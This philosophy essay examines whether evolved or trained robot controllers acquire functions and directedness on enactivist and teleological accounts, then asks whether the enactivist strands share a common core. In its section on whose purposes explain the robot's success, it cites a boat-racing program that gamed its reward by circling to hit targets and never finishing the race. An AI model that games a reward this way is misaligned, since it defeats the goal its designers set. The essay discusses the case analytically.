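On Justin Garson's generalised account, set out in a 2017 paper, a thing can get a function without being copied, if it persists when its rivals do not and does so because of what it does. One of his main cases is the brain, where some connections between neurons survive at the expense of others. Garson also requires the rivals to affect one another's chances of persisting. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness doesn't have the function of preserving rocks, because one rock's survival makes no difference to another's.

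The trained controller's two responses affect each other because their probabilities must add up to 1. When the probability of turning towards the light rises to 0.73, the probability of turning away falls to 0.27. Turning towards the light prevailed because it took the robot to the lamp, so on Garson's account its function is plausibly to take the robot there, whatever the engineers intended.

His account applies less clearly to larger systems. A modern training program may adjust millions of connections by tiny amounts after each batch of trials, and a robot's motors may have a continuous range of settings. In such cases it is hard to say which things are competing. Training of this kind may be more like a potter gradually shaping a bowl than like selection among rival bowls.

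Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno (2009) proposed an organisational account of function that does not rely on selection. On their view, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system whose organisation in turn produces or maintains that part. The heart keeps the body alive by circulating blood, and the body repairs the heart.

Neither robot's behaviour has a function of this kind. Even if approaching the lamp recharged the battery and kept the robot running, the robot wouldn't rebuild its motors or connections. Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robots come closer, because their habits fade unless the robots repeat them, but the program that makes the habits possible doesn't depend on the habits.

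Hutto and Myin adapted their account from Millikan's, so they are more likely to accept a selection history than to require self-maintenance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that supporters of these theories usually allow for natural selection "or some other similar process". If artificial evolution is similar enough, the evolved controller is the better candidate for a basic mind. The trained controller is a candidate if what Hutto and Satne call learning histories include learning from a reward that someone else set.

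### Whose purposes explain the robot's success

A critic may say that the engineers' purposes explain why the robots succeed, because the engineers decided that reaching the lamp would count as success.

Shepherds made a similar decision when they bred Border collies to crouch and stare at sheep, yet the dog's stare is directed at the sheep. The critic can answer that dogs could already track other animals, so breeders only modified a directedness that natural selection had produced. The comparison therefore shows that the selector's purpose doesn't prevent a response from being directed at something, but it doesn't show that artificial selection can produce directedness where none existed.

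A stronger point in the robot's favour is that training can produce behaviour its designers didn't want. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race.

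If the program's behaviour gets its function from what the engineers wanted, then circling is a malfunction. But training strengthened circling because it hit the targets, so on Garson's account its function is to hit them. The critic is therefore right about functions that derive from designers' intentions but not about those that come from reinforcement, which Hutto and Myin would have to rely on if they wanted to credit a trained robot with targets of its own.

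The engineers did also choose the scoring rule, though they misjudged its effects, but the frog didn't choose the conditions under which its ancestors survived. On a modest conception of autonomy that Degenaar and O'Regan describe without endorsing, an aim can be a system's own even if it came from outside. Matthen compares a robot's design to knowledge that an animal inherits. Hutto and Myin would reject his conclusion because he thinks the robot's internal signals have content, but the comparison is a reasonable answer to this critic.

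### Whether the robot has to benefit

When an ancestral frog caught a fly, it got food. Abramova and Villalobos describe such benefits as part of Hutto's explanation, but a controller does not benefit when a program copies it.

Natural selection doesn't always benefit the individual either. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but the sting still has the function of defending the colony. Stinging spread because colonies whose workers stung intruders left more descendants. If copying is what matters, the evolved controller does not need to gain anything from reaching the lamp.

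Reinforcement is a harder case, because nothing copies the trained controller. Rats will learn to run a maze for saccharin, which doesn't nourish them, so an animal can learn from a reward that does it no good. But sweetness presumably became rewarding because sweet things usually fed the rats' ancestors, whereas the robot's reward has never been connected to anything a robot needs.

Anyone who thinks this difference is decisive believes that functions must ultimately serve a being with needs. They should then prefer the organisational account, or something like it, and the robots' histories will not matter. Hutto and Myin could not easily give this answer, because they would need to explain what gives an organism needs, and Froese already accuses them of failing to explain that.

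### From having a function to being directed at something

Hearts and can openers have functions, but a heart isn't directed at blood in the way a frog is directed at a fly. Training could likewise give a robot's behaviour a function without the robot being directed at anything.

Matthen asks a related question about Hutto and Myin's account of animals. If cognition is just interaction with the world, how does it differ from wrestling? Wrestling relates two people without being *about* anyone. Someone who wrestles with the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, is wrestling with that man whether or not they know how tall he is.

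Hutto answers, in a 2008 passage that Abramova and Villalobos quote, that directedness is "an attitude of the whole organism expressed in their behaviour". An organism is sensitive to certain things and pursues them, while a heart only contributes to this. In this respect, the lamp robot is more like the frog than the heart. The whole robot turns when the lamp moves, because turning that way led earlier controllers, or the same controller on earlier trials, to the lamp.

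But a thermostat also responds to one feature of its surroundings, and manufacturers keep making thermostats because earlier ones kept rooms warm. If a history of successful copying and a selective response were enough for a basic mind, thermostats would have one. Hutto and Myin could avoid this conclusion by using Fulda's idea of an adaptive agent that can vary what it does. If someone put a box between the robot and the lamp, a simple controller might push against the box forever, while a controller trained in many different rooms might go round it. Some trained robots would pass this test, but thermostats would not.

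However, Hutto and Myin refer in their post to *living*, adaptive agents. If they mean that only living things can have basic minds, they need a reason beyond their appeal to history. Autopoietic enactivists have one, but to use it Hutto and Myin would have to accept much more of the autopoietic account than they have so far.

### Training without lamps

A further problem is that the evolved controller guides a robot towards a real lamp, although none of the controller's ancestors ever came near one. Hutto and Satne explain an organism's present tendencies by "what ancestral organisms interacted with in their environments". The controller's ancestors interacted with a simulation, in which engineers had chosen numbers to represent a lamp.

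On a strict reading, the history of a robot trained only in simulation gives it no target in the physical world. It might be directed at certain patterns of input, which lamps happen to cause. Engineers could fix this by continuing the selection with physical robots and copying the controllers that reach actual lamps. They could also let the robot keep learning after installation, so that real successes strengthen its responses. A robot's time at work could therefore matter more than much longer training in simulation.

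Something similar applies to language models, which according to Rafiee and Sutton learn by imitating patterns in human-written text. Initial training strengthens whatever helps a model predict the next piece of text. A model may learn to continue sentences about frogs and flies without any frog or fly playing a part in its successes. On Hutto and Myin's premises, this training could direct the model at most towards text. They trace content to practices in which people correct one another, and imitating the text those practices produce is not obviously a way of taking part in them. Later training, in which people reward some answers and not others, looks more like correction, though the model may only be learning which answers people approve of.

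### Swampman and his machine counterpart

Davidson introduced Swampman in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). In this thought experiment, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes to Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson concluded that it would have no thoughts and would mean nothing by its words, because it had never encountered the people or things it seemed to be talking about.

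| Account of function | Evolved controller | Trained controller | Swampman's heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan, through copying | Yes | Only once engineers copy it | No |
| Millikan, derived from a maker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Garson | Yes | Yes, if its responses compete | No |
| Organisational | No | No | Yes, as soon as his body maintains it |

On the accounts that rely on selection or design, the lamp robots' behaviour can have a function, but Swampman's heartbeat has none, even though he is alive. Hutto and Myin's view has the same consequence for directedness. If Swampman reached for a glass of water, his reaching would not be directed at anything, because no history would connect it with water. Hutto and Myin don't explain feeling by selection, so they could allow that he felt thirsty and saw the glass, but this makes it even harder to believe that he wasn't reaching *for* it.

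Degenaar and O'Regan use Swampman to argue that experience doesn't depend on having a past, and they make the same point with robots for readers who find Swampman too far-fetched. Whether engineers designed a robot's abilities or the robot developed them over time, they argue, we can explain what the abilities consist in without knowing where they came from. Their argument is about experience, so it doesn't directly refute the claim that being directed at a target requires a past. Still, if a present ability to track and reach a glass is enough for perceiving it, it is hard to see why being directed at it should require a past.

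Some machine controllers are simple enough to be duplicated by chance. If a controller has ten connections, each with 16 possible strengths, there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible controllers. A computer generating them at random would produce an exact copy of the evolved lamp-seeking controller about once in that many attempts. The two files would be identical, but on a historical view only the evolved one could give a robot a target. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an online forum post, makes a similar comparison with gas particles that happen to spell out "1+1=2" somewhere in a vast universe over a vast span of time.

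If an engineer instead tested all the random controllers and kept the one that reached the lamp, that controller would be there because of what it did, not by accident. A single round of testing might then be enough history, but it seems odd that so small a difference in a controller's past could decide whether the robot running it has a mind.

Hutto and Myin could say that other familiar categories depend on the past. Davidson's comparison was with sunburn, which has to come from the sun, so identical damage from a lamp is not sunburn. Millikan accepted in 1984 that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions. Hutto and Myin could add that Swampman would not lack a history for long, because he would start learning from his dealings with water as soon as he drank some. The random controller could also acquire a history if it went on learning.

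But we explain how sunburned skin behaves by the damage to it, not by the fact that the sun caused the damage. Targets that depend on ancestral history also have the limitation that Hutto and Myin found in teleosemantic content, since they can explain why a frog snaps at flies but not how it catches one. If Hutto and Myin accept this limitation, they can consistently say that one lamp robot has a basic mind and its accidental duplicate does not. But without records of which file was which, an engineer could not find out which robot had the mind by studying them.

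## Whether the three strands share a common core

Enactivists from the three strands would ask different questions about the lamp-seeking robot. Thompson would ask whether its processes sustain one another, O'Regan what it can do and think about, and Hutto and Myin how it came to approach lamps. If a single theory lay behind these questions, evidence for one strand would support the others, and it would make sense to ask what enactivism implies about machines. Several philosophers have tried to say what that theory is, and some now doubt that it exists.

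### Where different authors draw the lines

Ward and colleagues treat autopoietic, sensorimotor and radical enactivism as three "semi-distinct currents" that come from *The Embodied Mind*. They think all three are committed to understanding cognition as rooted in people's "engaged, bodily lives". But many philosophers who describe the mind as embodied or extended would accept this too, without calling themselves enactivists.

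Other authors divide enactivism according to the question they care about. Degenaar and O'Regan recognise only two positions, because they want to know whether self-production is part of perceptual consciousness. Barandiaran also names two groups, autonomists and sensorimotor enactivists, but he lets them overlap and places himself in both. In his division, Hutto and Myin belong with O'Regan, since all three explain cognition by interaction with the world and say little about autonomy.

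Barandiaran regards autonomy as the idea that enactivism began with and then neglected. "To enact" can mean both to act and to make a law, and he thinks autonomy explains both how an agent comes to exist and where its norms come from. He blames the neglect partly on autonomy's own supporters. In his view, they tied it too closely to metabolism, and they described the nervous system as closed in on itself, which fitted badly with the claim that experience depends on interaction with the world. They also lacked a good model of autonomy in behaviour, which his simulated robots and theory of habits are meant to provide.

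Thompson uses "enactive" more narrowly. In his 2018 review of Hutto and Myin's *Evolving Enactivism* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reserved "the enactive approach" for a research programme based on two ideas, biological autonomy and the view that embodied interaction constitutes cognition without inner representations. He finds only the second idea in the sensorimotor theory, and he calls the book "enactive mostly in name only".

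Di Paolo and Thompson insist on the second pillar because most embodied approaches treat the body as something already marked out, such as an anatomical structure or a set of senses and limbs. A living body, however, produces and maintains the distinction between itself and its surroundings. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that any adequate explanation of how a body can be a cognitive system has to take this into account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats the self-sustaining activity of living creatures as a "cornerstone commitment" of enactivism.

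Ward has since moved towards Thompson's usage. In *What Is Enactivism?* (2026), Ward calls it "distortive and unhelpful" to apply the word to every approach that emphasises loops of sensing and moving. This broad usage leaves out three commitments of *The Embodied Mind*: the continuity of life and mind, the primacy of experience, and the idea that science and people's understanding of themselves should shape each other.

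*The Embodied Mind* used "enactive" broadly, which is a difficulty for the narrow usage. Its two-point definition mentions perception, action and cognitive structures, but neither life nor autonomy, so a sensorimotor theorist can endorse it. The book also presented Brooks's robots as examples of enactive cognitive science, although they did not produce themselves. Thompson can reply that the definition was only a summary, and that the rest of the book relied heavily on autonomy. Both usages therefore have some support in the founding text.

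### Hutto's plan to unify the strands

Hutto (2017), in *REC*, avoids the question of which strand is the real one. He describes radical enactivism as a programme for improving the other varieties and combining them into a single rival to cognitivism, rather than as a further variety. Ward and colleagues quote its aim to "cleanse, purify, strengthen and unify" theories that reject representations.

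Hutto calls this procedure "RECtifying", after the initials of "Radically Enactive Cognition". He takes an existing theory, removes whatever implies that basic minds have content, and keeps the rest. The sensorimotor theory would lose its appeal to knowledge, and the autopoietic theory its talk of meaning. Hutto thinks the same can be done even with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. In *Evolving Enactivism*, he and Myin replace these predictions, which could be false, with bodily expectations that have no content.

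In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article, Thompson objects that the procedure removes too much. A low wall can look climbable to a child and like a seat to a tired adult. Phenomenologists count such differences in appearance as part of the content of perception, even if no inner state represents the wall. Thompson thinks that Hutto and Myin's narrower use of "content" conflates the question of whether content requires conditions of satisfaction with the question of whether those conditions require representations.

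Some of this dispute is about the word "content". Hutto and Myin could accept that the wall looks different to the child and the adult without calling the difference content. But they also use natural selection to explain what a response is directed at, and Thompson says that supporters of the enactive approach have long criticised such explanations. In their view, selection can't account for the autonomy of living things or for the norms that come with it. Autopoietic enactivists who joined Hutto's collective would have to accept an explanation they reject, as well as give up some vocabulary, so his plan would unite the strands largely on radical enactivism's terms.

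### Testing the candidate cores

A common core should be something that all three strands accept and that distinguishes enactivists from their neighbours. The most useful neighbours to compare them with are Gibson and his followers in ecological psychology, because they agree with enactivists about so much.

The rejection of representations may not be the common core, even though enactivists define themselves against cognitivism. The sensorimotor strand is divided over it. O'Regan is largely indifferent to how a brain or machine implements perception. Ward and colleagues report that Anil Seth has combined the sensorimotor theory with predictive processing, whereas Buhrmann and colleagues modelled it with equations that need no representations. The autopoietic strand may be less opposed to representations than it seems. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, interprets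 it as a biologically grounded functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by the roles they play, and thinks it is compatible with representation and computation if these are understood in a modest, deflationary way. Radical enactivists reject representations only in basic minds, and Gibson, who was not an enactivist, rejected them in perception.

*The Embodied Mind*'s claim that perception consists in perceptually guided action is a better candidate for a common core. Thompson accepts it, and even Hutto's reduced version of the sensorimotor theory keeps the idea that seeing is an activity. But the claim must be loosened to include O'Regan, who thinks that being ready for the effects of movement is enough for perception, and Gibson, who was not an enactivist, could accept the loosened version.

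Varela, Thompson and Rosch separated themselves from Gibson by claiming that an organism and its world determine each other. As they read him, Gibson thought the features that guide an animal's behaviour were already there for the animal to find. Sensorimotor enactivists are usually neutral on whether colours and other perceptible qualities exist independently of perceivers, and so are Hutto and Myin. Witzel and colleagues' finding that colour categories depend mainly on surfaces fits comfortably with the view that Varela, Thompson and Rosch opposed. Everyone, including cognitivists, can accept a weaker version of their claim, that what an environment offers depends on the animal, as grass is food for a cow but not for a frog.

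Strong life–mind continuity would distinguish enactivists well, but O'Regan rejects it, Noë is only partly sympathetic, and Hutto and Myin are not committed to it. Enactivists do not share a belief in autonomy either. O'Regan explicitly rejects it as part of his explanation, and Hutto and Myin give it no comparable role.

| Candidate core | Autopoietic | Sensorimotor | Radical | Would it exclude Gibson? |
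|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting representations | Mostly accepts | Divided | Accepts for basic minds | No |
| Perception as action | Accepts | Accepts, if readiness to act is enough | Accepts | No |
| Co-determination of organism and world | Accepts | Usually neutral | Neutral | Yes, in its strong form |
| Strong life–mind continuity | Accepts | O'Regan rejects it; Noë is partly sympathetic | Not committed | Yes |
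| Autonomy | Accepts | O'Regan rejects it; Barandiaran adds it | Gives it no central role | Yes |

*Beyond Control* (2026) mentions another candidate, purposiveness, which some regard as the core of the enactive approach. Others see purposes as a temporary aid that mathematical analyses of dynamical systems will eventually replace. All three strands use some idea of purpose, but Thompson traces purposes to self-maintenance, Hutto and Myin to natural selection, and O'Regan and Noë, in the case of the missile, to its designers. Millikan also has an account of purposes, though she accepts representations.

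No candidate is accepted by all three strands and also excludes Gibson. The autopoietic strand accepts nearly everything in the table, which supports Thompson's and Ward's view that it continues the original project and the other two adopted parts of it. But a sensorimotor theorist can reply that the parts their strand dropped were mistakes, so descent from *The Embodied Mind* is not evidence that all the autopoietic strand's claims are true.

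Barandiaran's case for autonomy is more persuasive as a claim about what the other strands need than about what they already believe. In his view, O'Regan and Noë refer to perceivers, and Hutto and Myin to organisms, without explaining what makes something a perceiver or an organism. If he is right, a theory of autonomy could join the strands by filling the same gap in each. But O'Regan thinks he can explain the perceiver by cognitive and social capacities, so he would have to be persuaded that there is a gap.

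### A rival science or a philosophy of nature

Those who look for a common core assume that enactivism is a theory with claims to defend. In 2022, the philosophers Russell Meyer and Nick Brancazio questioned whether enactivists should present it as a scientific rival to cognitivism.

Meyer and Brancazio use the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions as their standard. Kuhn held that scientists abandon a framework when it repeatedly fails to solve problems that they themselves regard as pressing. Enactivists often point out that cognitivism doesn't explain lived experience, but many cognitivists never set out to explain it, and Meyer and Brancazio compare the complaint to calling a car faulty because it can't fly.

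Meyer and Brancazio's main example is the false-belief test. A child watches one doll put a toy somewhere and leave. A second doll then moves the toy, and the experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. Children under four usually choose the new place, while older children choose the place where the first doll left it. Cognitivists conclude that the older children have developed the ability to infer what other people believe. Enactivists such as Gallagher think that people mostly perceive one another's intentions directly, and that the test requires a more specialised skill of explaining someone's reasons, which children acquire through language and social practice. Each side can explain the results using its own assumptions about what social understanding is, so Meyer and Brancazio see no neutral way to choose between them.

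The example shows that this test can't decide the matter, but two theories that predict the same result in one experiment may predict different results in another. For instance, Philipona and O'Regan's colour model made predictions about colour names that could have turned out wrong, although the success of those predictions doesn't refute cognitivism.

Meyer and Brancazio also consider the argument that enactivism is simpler or closer to everyday experience. They reply that such preferences don't overturn a productive science, and that enactivists' view of the mind depends on assumptions as much as cognitivists' does. They recommend treating enactivism as a philosophy of nature, as Gallagher had proposed. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used this term for work that combines the results of several sciences into a general picture of the world. Gallagher illustrates the need for a philosophy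 of nature with the example of a robot whose parts come from separate teams. Each part works well alone, but the assembled robot is clumsy because nobody considered how the parts would affect one another.

By 2023, Meyer and Brancazio were distinguishing two enactivist projects. Ward (2023) explains in *Utopian and Scientific Enactivism* that the utopian project aims at a coherent picture of embodied minds and their place in nature, so it should be judged by whether it makes philosophical sense. The scientific project uses enactive ideas to improve models and experiments, so it succeeds if working scientists find it useful. Meyer and Brancazio use Brooks to show why one project can succeed without the other. His robots succeeded by enactivist standards and influenced mainstream researchers more than enactivists' own work did, though he was indifferent to many enactivist tenets. Scientists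 could therefore benefit from some enactive ideas without accepting the rest.

Others resisted the division. van Es (2023), in *Scientific Enactivism and the Theory-Practice Dialectic*, argued that it hides how theory and practice develop through each other. Sanches de Oliveira (2023), in *The Point is to Change the World*, thought it useful for outside observers of enactivism but not for enactivists themselves. Ward accepted it as a temporary measure. Scientists who study the mind start from their own understanding of thought and experience, and their discoveries can change that understanding. Ward therefore concluded that the kind of enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* can't permanently separate its science from its view of human beings.

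The journal *Adaptive Behavior* took up the argument in a run of papers from December 2025 and published the introduction to a special issue, *Prospects for the Science of Enaction* (2026), in July 2026. The introduction describes enactivism as a framework that aimed to be all-encompassing. *Design for Autonomy* (2025) questions the split between scientific and utopian enactivism by applying enactive principles to how people interact with computers. Reynolds and Baedke use newer research on metabolism and microbes to answer the complaint that enactivists rely on speculation or on old experiments about sensing and moving. *Entangled Agencies* (2026) also draws on biology, but treats the enactive approach as one perspective among several, which focuses on individuals and needs others that focus on collectives.

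*Enactivism: Progressive, Pluralist—or Just Halfway Empiricism?* (2026) applies a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who thought a good research programme protects a "hard core" of principles but also makes new predictions. For example, astronomers protected Newton's mechanics by proposing an unknown planet, which they then found. The paper argues that enactivists protect their principles but are weaker on predictions, and sometimes ignore awkward facts, such as the representations that researchers added to Brooks's approach.

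Lakatos's standard makes the lack of a common core more serious for scientific enactivism as a *single* programme. Linden and colleagues' result with inverting glasses, if it was evidence against any strand, was evidence against the sensorimotor theory. It was not evidence against the claim that a bacterium makes sense of its surroundings. The strands seem to be separate programmes, each of which may succeed or fail on its own. A scientist who borrows one useful model need not worry about this, but anyone who wants a unified picture of mind in nature has to decide which claims belong in it.

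### What the label changes for machines

People who use "enactivism" in different senses can reach opposite conclusions about machines while citing the same tradition. In Thompson's narrow sense, a skilled robot that doesn't generate and sustain itself lacks half of what the enactive approach uses to explain minds. In the broad sense, O'Regan is an enactivist, and he expects conscious machines. The claim that enactivists think machines can't be conscious is therefore false in the broad sense, and it isn't quite right in the narrow sense, since Thompson allows that an artificial agent or robot may someday be autonomous and adaptive.

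The label "enactive" can also make a machine sound more mind-like than the evidence supports. A household robot that learned by acting, as Rafiee and Sutton recommend, might reasonably be sold as enactive. A buyer who knew the word from Thompson could assume that things matter to the robot, though learning by acting doesn't show this. Rafiee and Sutton treat perception and autonomy as separate criteria, so a robot could do well on the first and still fall short on the second.

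However, the narrow definition can't settle the dispute about whether robots can perceive. If an enactive theory must include a theory of autonomy, then the sensorimotor theory is incomplete as an enactive theory, but it may still be complete as a theory of seeing. O'Regan could stop calling his theory enactive and still hold that his robot sees the tomato. To show that he is wrong, Thompson needs the argument that only an autonomous system can have mastery, and the strength of that argument doesn't depend on what the theory is called.
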